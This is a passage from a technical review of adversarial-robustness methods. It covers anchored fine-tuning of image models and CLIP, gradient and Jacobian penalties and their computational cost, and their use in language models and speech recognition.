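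If every two classes are more than 2r apart, assigning each input to the class with the closest member is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r. An image changed by up to r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so it is assigned to the same class as before.

This rule requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, but a network has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any number of training examples, there are families of data distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, yet every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) describes another obstacle. Even when a robust classifier exists, it may have to be exponentially more complex than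 an accurate one.

The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the loss of clean accuracy comes from the data or from current training methods. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the methods, because robust networks do much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed that gap for two robust training methods and improved both clean and robust accuracy on test images. Better training can reduce the loss of clean accuracy, but nobody has shown that it can eliminate it on these datasets at the usual budgets.

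### Three ways to stay close to the original network

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has high clean accuracy, so one way to limit the cost is to preserve what the network does. The most direct method is anchoring, which penalises any departure from the original network's outputs or features (the numbers that a late layer computes from an image). It keeps a frozen copy f₀ of the original network and trains the new network f_θ to minimise

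L_rob(θ) + μ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

where L_rob is the loss on adversarial examples, x + δ is the attacked image and μ is the anchor weight. The second term is small when the new network treats the attacked image as the original network treated the clean one. If δ is zero, the term simply measures how far the network has drifted on clean images. It needs no labels. FARE, one of the methods for making CLIP more robust, trains on a term of this kind alone.

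Another approach is to restrict which parameters can change, either by freezing some layers or by allowing only low-rank updates. A low-rank update leaves a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices, so training changes only B and A. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, training changes 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benefit from low-rank updates. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet with TeCoA gave 52.5% clean accuracy with ordinary updates and 60.0% with low-rank ones. The paper's method, GRACE, combines low-rank updates, training against small changes to the weights, and a term that keeps clean and attacked features close together. It reached 74.2% clean accuracy, compared with 74.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 25.4% robust accuracy at 4/255.

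A loss of 0.7 points in clean accuracy would be very small for this budget. But Chopra and colleagues tested robustness with only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, the version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss, and testing with this attack alone has overestimated the robustness of other networks. The 10.8-point improvement in clean accuracy that they highlight is relative to CLIP before any fine-tuning on ImageNet, so it does not measure how much clean accuracy is lost by making the model robust.

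They also argue that networks lose their general abilities when the weights move too far, and report a correlation of −0.82 between the distance moved and accuracy on eight other datasets. Their figures include clear exceptions, so small changes to the weights don't guarantee a small loss of clean accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by 38% of their original size but lowered average accuracy on those datasets by only 2.1 points, while PMG-AFT, an adversarial method, moved them by 13% and lowered it by 14.1 points.

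The remaining method is to average the old and new weights after fine-tuning:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new

α runs from 0 (the old network) to 1 (the new one). WiSE-FT uses this average to preserve CLIP's general abilities during ordinary fine-tuning. In tests by Chopra and colleagues, WiSE-FT had 70.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet but 0% robust accuracy, because neither network it averaged was robust. Averaging can help balance accuracy and robustness only if one of the two networks is robust.

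### Place recognition with a limit on the clean cost

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) provides the clearest test of anchoring. A place-recognition network turns a camera image into a list of numbers called a descriptor and finds the closest descriptor in a database of photographs with known locations. Recall is the share of images for which the closest match shows the right place. Under an attack at 1/255, recall fell to almost zero for two publicly released networks, SuperVLAD and BoQ.

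Kira and colleagues fine-tuned both networks with a sum of three terms. The first was the ordinary loss on clean images. The second was a ranking loss, which requires the attacked image to be closer to a photograph of the right place than to photographs of other places. The third was the anchor, the squared distance between the fine-tuned network's descriptor of the attacked image and the original network's descriptor of the clean one. They trained for one epoch without attacks, then raised the perturbation budget to 4/255 over five epochs.

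For comparison, they ran plain adversarial fine-tuning with the same attack and schedule, but without the anchor and with a simpler ranking loss. Before the experiments, they limited the acceptable drop in clean recall to 5 points. Among the checkpoints within that limit, they picked the one with the highest average recall under PGD-10 at 2/255 and 4/255 on a validation set.

With the anchor, SuperVLAD reached 47.3% robust recall and lost 4.6 points of clean recall, while BoQ reached 55.3% and lost 4.7 points. Plain adversarial fine-tuning produced no checkpoint within the limit on clean-recall loss for either network. At the first check, after three epochs, SuperVLAD had already lost 9.5 points and BoQ 6.9. Both networks eventually became more robust than their anchored versions, but only after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points of clean recall, respectively.

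The two methods also used different ranking losses, so a separate run on SuperVLAD gives a better measure of the anchor's effect. In that run, Kira and colleagues removed only the anchor from an earlier version of their method. Without it, the most robust checkpoint had a robust recall of 50.8% and a clean drop of 11.1 points, whereas the same version with the anchor reached 42.1% within the 5-point limit. The anchor thus reduced robustness but made the clean drop much smaller. Plain adversarial fine-tuning might also have stayed within the limit with a lower weight on the ranking loss or a smaller training budget, but they did not try either.

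In short trial runs, training the whole network gave 35.4% robust recall, while freezing its first four or eight transformer blocks gave at most 0.15%.

The limit on the loss of clean accuracy did not hold on new data. The table shows SuperVLAD's average recall on four test sets under a stronger attack with 100 steps, using the most robust checkpoint from each method.

| SuperVLAD | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
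|---|---|---|---|
| Released network | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 61.7% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| Anchored fine-tuning | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |

The anchored network lost 12.3 points of clean recall on average. It lost 1.6 points on one set of city images, but 17 and 21 points on two sets with large changes in season or lighting. Anyone setting a limit on this loss should therefore measure it on images from the place where the system will operate. Some of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself, since a network that Kira and colleagues fine-tuned without attacks lost up to 6.5 points.

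Anchoring is also less attractive against stronger attacks. At 2/255, the anchored network is as robust as one trained with plain adversarial fine-tuning and has ten more points of clean recall. At 4/255, it is 9.2 points less robust. Running the attack for 500 steps did not lower the anchored network's recall further, but Kira and colleagues did not test a gradient-free attack.

### Anchoring CLIP at a small budget

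Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, fine-tuned CLIP on a million captioned images from the web. They attacked the images at 1/255 and trained the image encoder to match each attacked image with its caption, as in CLIP's original training. They also added two anchoring terms. The feature term keeps the attacked image's features close to the original CLIP's features for the same attacked image and to the fine-tuned network's features for the clean image. The output term does the same for the probabilities of matching each caption.

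The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 1/255. The last three rows show earlier methods, which Xing and colleagues retrained on ImageNet. PMG-AFT adds a term to TeCoA that keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original CLIP.

| Training | Clean | Robust | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Web captions, no anchor | 54.3% | 34.9% | 7.8 points |
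| With output term | 53.9% | 37.4% | 8.2 points |
| With feature term | 57.5% | 35.0% | 4.5 points |
| With both terms | 55.8% | 37.7% | 6.2 points |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% | 10.7 points |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% | 7.8 points |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% | 2.6 points |

The feature term cuts the loss of clean accuracy by about two-fifths without reducing robustness. The output term increases robustness but loses slightly more clean accuracy. A similar output term improved both clean accuracy and robustness when PMG-AFT added it to TeCoA, so the term's effect depends on the rest of the training. FARE, which relies entirely on keeping features close to their original values, loses the least clean accuracy but is also by far the least robust of the fine-tuned networks.

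Each term in the web-caption experiment both keeps the new network close to the original CLIP and requires it to represent clean and attacked images similarly, so the results don't show which part preserves clean accuracy. The perturbation budget is also only 1/255, a quarter of the usual 4/255. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the network trained with both terms was 4.0% accurate.

### What can happen without an anchor

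Stability alone is a poor training goal, because a network that gives the same output for every image is perfectly stable. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, demonstrated this with JPEG compression, which alters an image slightly but is not an attack. They fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on 20,000 unlabelled ImageNet images to minimise

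−cos(f_θ(x), f_θ(x′)) − μ cos(f₀(x), f_θ(x))

Here x′ is the compressed image, and cos is the cosine similarity between two embeddings (CLIP's final features), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The first term rewards stability under compression, and the second is the anchor.

Stability was measured as the radius of the smallest ball containing an image's embeddings at several compression levels, so a smaller radius means a more stable network. Before fine-tuning, the average radius was 0.084 and clean accuracy on ImageNet was 68.4%.

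| Anchor weight μ | Radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 67.99% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.31% |

Without the anchor, the embeddings became almost perfectly stable, but accuracy fell close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. A weight of 1 kept clean accuracy within half a percentage point of the original but reduced the radius by only about 30%.

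Penalty fine-tuning usually avoids this kind of collapse by keeping the ordinary training loss, which requires labels and protects accuracy only on the labeled task. An anchor could also protect a general-purpose network's accuracy on other tasks. None of these 2026 studies combines an anchor with a penalty on the input gradient or the Jacobian, so it is unknown how an anchor would affect the clean accuracy lost in penalty fine-tuning.

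### Starting from the robust network instead

In an earlier paper, *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023), Zhu, Hu and colleagues reversed the order. They fine-tuned an adversarially trained network on clean images to recover some accuracy. Their method, RiFT, first identifies the layer that matters least for robustness by changing the weights of one layer at a time, by up to 10% of their size, in the way that most increases the loss on adversarial examples. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the worst such change lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points for one layer and by 53 points for another.

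RiFT then trains only the least important layer on clean images for ten epochs. Finally, it averages the weights before and after this training, choosing the α that gives the highest clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy by no more than 0.1 points.

RiFT raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.4% and left its accuracy under PGD-10 at 53.6%. Fine-tuning all the layers gave about the same clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by a point. Across three networks and three datasets, RiFT raised clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2.5 points with almost no change in robustness. These gains may be slightly too high, because Zhu and colleagues used test accuracy to choose which weights to keep.

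RiFT recovers only a small part of the lost clean accuracy. A standard ResNet-18 reaches about 93% on CIFAR-10, so RiFT narrowed the gap from roughly 11.5 points to 9.5. For a WideResNet with a standard accuracy of about 95%, it raised clean accuracy only from 87.4% to 87.9%.

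## How much computation does it save?

On ImageNet, starting adversarial training from an existing checkpoint cuts computation by about two-thirds, not counting the checkpoint's own training, because fewer steps are needed. Replacing the attack with a gradient penalty then removes about three-eighths of the remaining computation, because each step requires less.

### The cost of one step

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes Swin-B needs for each batch and timed them on eight V100 GPUs, averaging three runs.

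| Training | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch | Time relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.85 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial training, PGD-3 | 8 | 2.94 | 3.9 |

Training times closely follow the pass counts. *TASER* (2026) reports almost the same overhead for a different smoothness penalty, which made standard training take 2.45 times as long. The same penalty lengthened adversarial training by only 17% to 27%, because each adversarial step already takes so long.

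How much computation the penalty saves depends on the attack used in adversarial training. Seven-step PGD training takes more than three times as many passes as the penalty, but FGSM training takes one pass fewer than the penalty.

On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman measured 2.1 hours for standard training, 5.2 hours for training with an input-gradient penalty and 12.1 hours for seven-step PGD adversarial training. The penalised network was less robust than the adversarially trained one, with 41.3% accuracy compared with 54.0% under the best of four attacks on each image at a perturbation size of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was higher, at 91.0% compared with 83.7%.

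### Why a gradient penalty needs extra passes

A gradient penalty uses the input gradient g, which takes one forward and one backward pass to compute. To make g smaller, training also requires the derivatives of g with respect to the parameters θ, so the software has to differentiate g again. This procedure, called double backpropagation, produces mixed partial derivatives, taken once with respect to the pixels and once with respect to the parameters.

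A network with a single weight w shows the difference. Suppose it predicts wx and has the loss ½(wx − y)². Its input gradient is g = w(wx − y), and the penalty is g². With w = 2, x = 1 and y = 1, g is 2 and the penalty is 4. The derivative of g with respect to w is 2wx − y = 3, so the derivative of the penalty is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. An ordinary backward pass computes only the derivative of the loss with respect to w, which is 1.

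In a deep network, the second differentiation goes back through both the first backward pass and the forward pass. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not say what each of their five passes does, but two of them produce the input gradient, which leaves three for the second differentiation.

Double backpropagation also needs more memory. Ordinary training stores each layer's output during the forward pass and can discard it once the backward pass has used it. Double backpropagation has to keep those outputs, along with the intermediate results of the first backward pass, until the second differentiation is complete. PGD takes longer but needs little extra memory, because it can discard the stored outputs from each attack step before starting the next. If standard training already fills a graphics card's memory, adding a penalty may therefore require smaller batches, which the pass count doesn't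 reflect.

### One gradient per class

A backward pass gives the derivatives of a single number. The loss is one number, so its input gradient takes one backward pass. The Jacobian has a row for each of the K logits, so computing it exactly takes K backward passes, which means ten for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet.

Jakubovitz and Giryes describe the overhead of their Jacobian penalty as one additional backpropagation step, but they also state that it requires K gradients, one per class, so their description understates the computation when there are many classes. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) say the exact penalty takes too much computation for problems the size of ImageNet.

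The cross-Lipschitz penalty has one term for every pair of classes, so K classes give K(K − 1)/2 terms. That is 45 terms for ten classes, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. Each term uses the difference between two of the same K gradients, so the pairs require no further backward passes, but they add a lot of arithmetic.

Expanding the squares avoids most of that arithmetic, because it reduces the sum over pairs to an expression in the K gradients and their total. Jakubovitz and Giryes found the cross-Lipschitz penalty too slow to run on CIFAR-100, but in this form it should take little longer than the exact Jacobian penalty, even on that dataset.

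### Random projections

Hoffman and colleagues estimate the Jacobian norm without computing every row. They draw a random vector v with K entries and length 1, with all directions equally likely, and multiply it by the logits to get a single number, v·z. One backward pass then gives the gradient of that number, which is a random mixture of the Jacobian's rows. On average over v,

‖J‖_F² = K · E[ ‖∂(v·z)/∂x‖² ]

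The formula holds because the product of two different entries of v averages zero, while the square of each entry averages 1/K. With n random vectors v₁ to v_n, the estimate is

‖J‖_F² ≈ (K/n) · Σ_m ‖∂(v_m·z)/∂x‖²

The corresponding formula in the paper omits the factor K, but the paper's algorithm includes it. Using the formula as printed would make the penalty K times too weak.

A Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has a squared norm of 10. The vector v = (1, 0) gives an estimate of 2 × 9 = 18, and v = (0, 1) gives 2 × 1 = 2. Averaged over all directions, the estimate is exactly 10.

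A single estimate can therefore be far off, but Hoffman and colleagues show that its variance, divided by the square of the true value, is at most 2(K − 1)/(K + 2), where K is the number of classes. For ten classes this is 1.5, so the typical error for one image is at most about 122% of the true value. If the errors are independent and the images have similar Jacobian norms, averaging over a batch of 100 reduces that to about 12%. With a thousand classes, the error for the same batch size is about 14%, so more classes hardly increase the number of random vectors needed.

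On MNIST, with batches of 100, one random vector per image gave nearly the same test accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already reported that a random projection did not reduce accuracy.

Training with one projection took 1.3 times as long as standard training for a small MNIST network and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The overhead is similar to that of an input-gradient penalty, as expected, since both methods apply double backpropagation to a single number. Hoffman and colleagues also used the method on ImageNet, where the exact penalty would have needed a thousand backward passes per batch.

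The random vector can also go at the input. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes drawing a vector u with one independent normal entry per pixel value and computing Ju during a forward pass. The average of ‖Ju‖² is ‖J‖_F², with no factor of K.

### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation altogether. They estimate the gradient's length from the change in the loss over a short step h:

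‖∇ₓL(x)‖² ≈ ( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )²

Here d is the input gradient scaled to length 1. One backward pass finds d, and the software then treats it as a fixed direction, even though it depends on θ. The right-hand side contains only two ordinary losses, so an ordinary backward pass can differentiate it with respect to θ.

For the loss L(x) = x² at x = 1, the gradient is 2 and its square is 4. A step of h = 0.01 raises the loss from 1 to 1.0201, which gives an estimated gradient of 2.01 and an estimated square of about 4.04. The excess comes from the upward curvature of the loss. Finlay and Oberman regard this error as useful because lowering the estimate also tends to reduce upward curvature near the image.

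CURE also uses a finite step, but it compares two gradients instead of two losses, so it still has to differentiate a gradient with respect to the parameters.

Finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks of the size used for MNIST, and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. The gain comes from using only ordinary passes, which software handles more efficiently, and not from the number of passes. The method takes five: a forward and a backward pass to find d, a forward pass on the shifted image, and a backward pass for each of the two losses.

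On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with this penalty in about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Standard training took 20.3 hours. They describe the increase as 50%, but it is 61% to 67% by their measured times, depending on the penalty weight.

The stronger of Finlay and Oberman's two penalties raised accuracy under attack at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.7%. These figures count an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five, which is much easier than the usual test. At 8/255, accuracy was only 4.1%. They did not run multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet because it would have taken too long, so their experiment shows that training with the penalty is feasible at that scale, but not how much robustness is lost by using it instead of adversarial training.

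### A full budget

The total computation is the number of epochs multiplied by the number of passes per batch. One unit is a single pass for every image in the training set, so an epoch of standard training takes two units. The table assumes 300 epochs for training from scratch and 100 for fine-tuning, as in the Swin-B experiments. Standard training therefore takes 600 units, which the last column adds for anyone who has no checkpoint.

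| Method | Epochs × passes | Cost with a free checkpoint | Cost if the checkpoint must be trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from scratch | 300 × 8 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Gradient penalty from scratch | 300 × 5 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 100 × 8 | 800 | 1,400 |
| Penalty fine-tuning | 100 × 5 | 500 | 1,100 |

If a checkpoint from standard training is already available, penalty fine-tuning uses about a fifth as much computation as adversarial training from scratch. Most of the saving comes from starting from the checkpoint. Adversarial fine-tuning reduces computation from 2,400 units to 800, and using the penalty instead saves another 300. If the checkpoint has to be trained first, the total is still less than half the computation of adversarial training from scratch.

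We can convert these units to days using the measured step times. If the timed batches held 512 images, as in the adversarial recipe, one ImageNet epoch has about 2,500 batches. On eight V100s, penalty fine-tuning would then take 5.3 days, adversarial fine-tuning 8.5 days, and adversarial training from scratch 25.5 days.

Penalty fine-tuning takes less computation than adversarial fine-tuning with PGD-3 only if it needs fewer than 1.6 times as many epochs. A ten-epoch adversarial schedule, like the one Jeddi and colleagues used, would take 80 units at eight passes per batch, the same as 16 epochs with the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not report how robust Swin-B is after so few epochs with the penalty.

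This budget doesn't count the computation used to train the initial checkpoint, which comes from standard training. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training and testing robust networks, reports a shortage of robust checkpoints for ImageNet.

### When the saving shrinks

The penalty saves no computation per step compared with one-step adversarial training. FGSM training takes four passes per batch, so 100 epochs take 400 units, less than the penalty's 500. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) combined FGSM with random starting points and standard techniques for fast training. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 after six minutes of training.

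The main danger of FGSM training is catastrophic overfitting, which began after about 43 epochs in the Swin-B experiments. By then, FGSM training had used 172 units of computation and the gradient penalty 215, and the two methods had produced nearly equal robustness. Stopping FGSM training just before overfitting begins could therefore give similar robustness for less computation, at least in a short run.

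Searching for a penalty weight λ can also use up the saving. Two full runs of penalty fine-tuning take 1,000 units, more than one run of adversarial fine-tuning, and five take more than adversarial training from scratch. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reduced the computation for their search by training the first penalised network for another 30 epochs at each new weight, which takes 150 units per weight. Trying four more weights this way brings the total to 1,100 units, compared with 2,500 for five full runs. However, the shorter runs may not give the same results as a full run at each weight. Adversarial training needs tuning too, but the attack that the network has to resist usually determines the perturbation budget.

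Fine-tuning also has to be repeated for each new checkpoint that must be robust. At 500 units each, five checkpoints take 2,500 units, more than the 2,400 for a single adversarial run from scratch. This matters if the alternative is to train one robust network and keep using it. If every new model would otherwise need its own adversarial run, the penalty saves 1,900 units per model.

For small networks, the absolute saving may not matter much. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports that PGD adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took about 1 hour and 22 minutes on one GH200, a recent data-centre processor. Cutting this by three-quarters would save about an hour.

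### The cost of the most robust models

The potential savings are much larger for models trained on web-scale data. Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP in about a week on a TPU v4-512, a cluster of 256 Google machine-learning chips, which comes to about 43,000 chip-hours. (The 512 refers to processor cores, and Google Cloud's *TPU v4* documentation lists two per chip.) Adversarially training the LLaVA model built on ΔCLIP took another day and a half on 32 A5000 graphics cards, or about 1,150 card-hours.

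Starting with small images reduced the computation needed. ΔCLIP processed about 5.12 billion samples at 112 × 112 pixels, 512 million at 224 × 224 and 128 million at 336 × 336. If the computation per pass grows in proportion to the number of pixels, using the largest size and four attack steps throughout would have taken about nine times as much computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had used a similar schedule, starting at 84 × 84 pixels, to reach 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

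More computation alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap in robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is more than 20 million times the roughly 4 × 10²² operations the ΔCLIP cluster could have performed in a week at its chips' peak speed.

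A gradient penalty would only slightly reduce the computation per step in a run like ΔCLIP's. Most of ΔCLIP's training used two attack steps, which take six passes per batch, while the penalty takes five. At that scale, nearly all the saving would have to come from starting with a finished model and training it on far fewer images.

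## Does the approach work for language and speech models?

There is less evidence for language and speech models than for image classifiers. Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, added a smoothness penalty during fine-tuning and raised the average test scores of five language models by 2.0 to 4.5 points. They did not test the models under attack. In speech recognition, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, combined adversarial fine-tuning with a penalty on inner representations. Under attack, the penalty prevented a further 1.7 to 4.7 errors per hundred words.

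### Why small steps are a problem in text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Penalties and gradient attacks treat the embedding as the input because it can change gradually. A derivative with respect to the token's number in the vocabulary would be meaningless, because token 501 is not a slightly larger version of token 500.

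However, a small change to an embedding rarely produces the embedding of another token. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2) and the nearest other word, "great", has (1.3, 0.6), which is 0.5 away. A gradient penalty that controls the model's behaviour only within 0.05 of "good" covers no other word. Protecting against a swap of "good" for "great" would require smooth behaviour ten times as far out. Adding or deleting a word changes the number of embeddings, so it isn't a small step.

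Training can also lower an embedding penalty without changing how the model handles text. If it multiplies every embedding by ten and divides the first layer's weights by ten, a simple network gives the same output as before for each sentence, but its gradient with respect to the embeddings is ten times smaller. The ordinary loss therefore doesn't penalize this rescaling. Freezing the embeddings prevents it.

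Some methods compare the model's output probabilities for a clean input and a perturbed one, instead of penalising derivatives. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) points out that such methods usually treat the output as a whole, although a perturbation may destabilise only parts of a long answer.

### How JacHess works

Jukić and Šnajder's method, JacHess, penalises first and second derivatives throughout the network. A language model passes the embeddings through a stack of blocks, each of which produces a new list of numbers for every token. Let J_k be the Jacobian of block k's output with respect to the input embeddings, and H_{k,d} the Hessian of the d-th number in that output. The penalty is

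Σ_k λ_k ( ‖J_k‖_F + Σ_{d in D_k} ‖H_{k,d}‖_F )

where D_k is a random sample of the output's dimensions, and the norms are summed over the tokens. Sampling is necessary because each dimension has its own Hessian. About ten dimensions per block worked best.

JacHess estimates the Jacobian norm with the random projections that Hoffman and colleagues used for images, but applies them to each block's output instead of the logits. For a Hessian, it computes the gradient of one output dimension, projects that gradient onto a random vector, and differentiates again.

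The simpler version of JacHess adds the penalty to the loss on the labelled training examples. The other version alternates between minimising the ordinary loss on labelled examples and minimising only the penalty on separate, unlabelled texts. Only the labelled phases protect accuracy and keep the outputs from collapsing to a constant.

Jukić and Šnajder used 1,000 unlabelled texts and at most 10,000 labelled examples for the larger tasks. They estimate that this made training take about 1.22 times as long. With equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled texts, training took 3.2 times as long.

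### What JacHess gains

JacHess was tested on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark that includes judging grammar, recognising sentiment and detecting paraphrases. The table gives average scores out of 100 over five runs. Continued pretraining, a comparison method, also uses unlabelled text from the task, but trains the model to predict words in it. The logit penalty is a Jacobian penalty on only the final outputs, computed on unlabelled text.

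| Model | Standard fine-tuning | Continued pretraining | Logit penalty | JacHess, training data | JacHess, unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 76.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 | 78.3 |
| OPT-125M | 69.4 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 82.6 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 84.4 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 87.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.8 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 89.5 |

With unlabelled data, JacHess did best on all five models. Continued pretraining gained less from the extra text, so access to that text doesn't fully explain the result. On the training data alone, JacHess did about as well as continued pretraining. For Llama-2-7B, the gain with unlabelled data was largest on grammar judgements (5.5 points) and smallest on sentence similarity (1.0 points).

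Most of the improvement seems to come from the second-derivative (Hessian) terms. Without them, Llama-2-7B scored 87.3, only half a point above standard fine-tuning. Giving the largest weights λ_k to the blocks that were already smoothest produced the 89.5 in the table, while giving them to the least smooth blocks lowered the score to 81.9, well below standard fine-tuning. These comparisons used the same development sets as the main results, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

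To test robustness, Jukić and Šnajder replaced up to 20% of the tokens with a marker for an unknown word. At 20%, Llama-2-7B scored 82.9 with JacHess and 78.6 without it. But JacHess had a 2.7-point lead on intact text, so only 1.6 points of the 4.3-point difference reflect better resistance to missing words. OPT-6.7B lost 5.7 points with or without JacHess, so JacHess's advantage on corrupted text came entirely from higher accuracy on intact text. The smallest model, OPT-125M, benefited more, losing 3.5 points with JacHess and 8.1 without it.

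JacHess also helped on text from other sources. A Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned with JacHess to detect paraphrases in questions scored 86.1 on news sentences, compared with 79.0 after standard fine-tuning. On the two-class tasks, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 3.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

None of this measures resistance to an attacker who chooses words to cause an error, or includes an adversarially trained model for comparison. A review, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), says that regularisation usually takes less computation than adversarial training but may protect less against targeted attacks.

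Lowering sensitivity may not be the most practical way to handle harmless changes such as typos or different formatting. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, found that such changes can shift a model's outputs in a consistent direction. They propose correcting the shift directly, for example by subtracting a constant from a logit. A model whose outputs change little under any small perturbation can't have a large average shift, so they go too far in arguing that lowering sensitivity can't solve the problem when the average shift is large. But correcting the shift may be much easier than making a whole language model smooth.

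### A penalty on inner representations in speech recognition

Audio is a continuous signal, so an attacker can add faint noise to a recording much as they might change the pixels of an image. Nafez and colleagues studied private speech recognisers that organisations build by fine-tuning public ones. Anyone can download the public base model and use it to create adversarial recordings, which often fool the private model too.

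Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words per hundred words in the correct transcript. Across four models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, recordings made to fool the base model raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4 to 92.6.

Their penalty compares two inner representations, taken from the output of the model's encoder, the part that processes the audio:

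R = (1/d) ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

Here h_t is the representation in the fine-tuned model, h_b the one in the frozen base model, δ the perturbation and d the number of values compared. The difference inside the norm has two parts:

h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x) = [h_t(x + δ) − h_t(x)] + [h_t(x) − h_b(x)]

The first bracket is the fine-tuned model's response to the perturbation. For a small δ it is approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the representation with respect to the audio. Reducing this response makes the model less sensitive in the direction of the attack, while a penalty on the whole Jacobian norm reduces sensitivity in every direction. The second bracket is the fine-tuned model's drift from the base model on clean audio, which the penalty also discourages.

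The full method trains with the penalty on clean recordings and two kinds of adversarial recordings. One kind targets the base model alone, and the other targets the base and fine-tuned models together. The table shows Whisper-Medium's word error rates in Polish (lower is better). In the fourth column, the attacker knows the defence and trains a similar model to attack. In the last column, the attacker has full access to the private model.

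| Training | Clean | Attack via base model | Attack via similar model | Attack with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9 | 44.0 | – | 57.0 |
| Examples against base model | 11.0 | 22.4 | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Examples against base model, with penalty | 10.8 | 19.5 | 56.6 | – |
| Full method without penalty | 12.8 | 28.4 | 45.8 | – |
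| Full method | 12.0 | 24.2 | 44.1 | 57.5 |

Most of the improvement over plain adversarial fine-tuning comes from the choice of training examples. Using examples made against the base model cuts the error rate from 44.0 to 22.4, and adding the penalty lowers it to 19.5. Removing the penalty from the full method raised the error rate under the base-model attack in all nine combinations of model and language tested. The penalty had a small effect on clean audio, sometimes raising the error rate and sometimes lowering it.

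Averaged over all four models and three languages, the full method had an error rate of 18.9 on clean audio and 27.8 under the base-model attack, compared with 20.3 and 42.8 for plain adversarial fine-tuning. Against an attacker with full access, however, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other in all four cases tested. The method therefore suits a private model built on a public one, but it isn't a generally stronger form of adversarial training.

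The penalty reduced the encoder's sensitivity, measured as the average squared length of Jδ, by a factor of 1.8 to 9.5, depending on the model and language. But the largest reduction, in wav2vec2 for Polish, lowered the error rate under attack by only 1.7 points, while a threefold reduction in Whisper-Medium lowered it by 4.2. The reduction in sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to how many transcription errors a penalty will prevent.

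Anchoring to the base model also contributed to the improvement. When Nafez and colleagues instead compared the perturbed representation with the fine-tuned model's own clean representation, the improvement was only 35% to 47% as large as with the anchored penalty, across two models and two languages.

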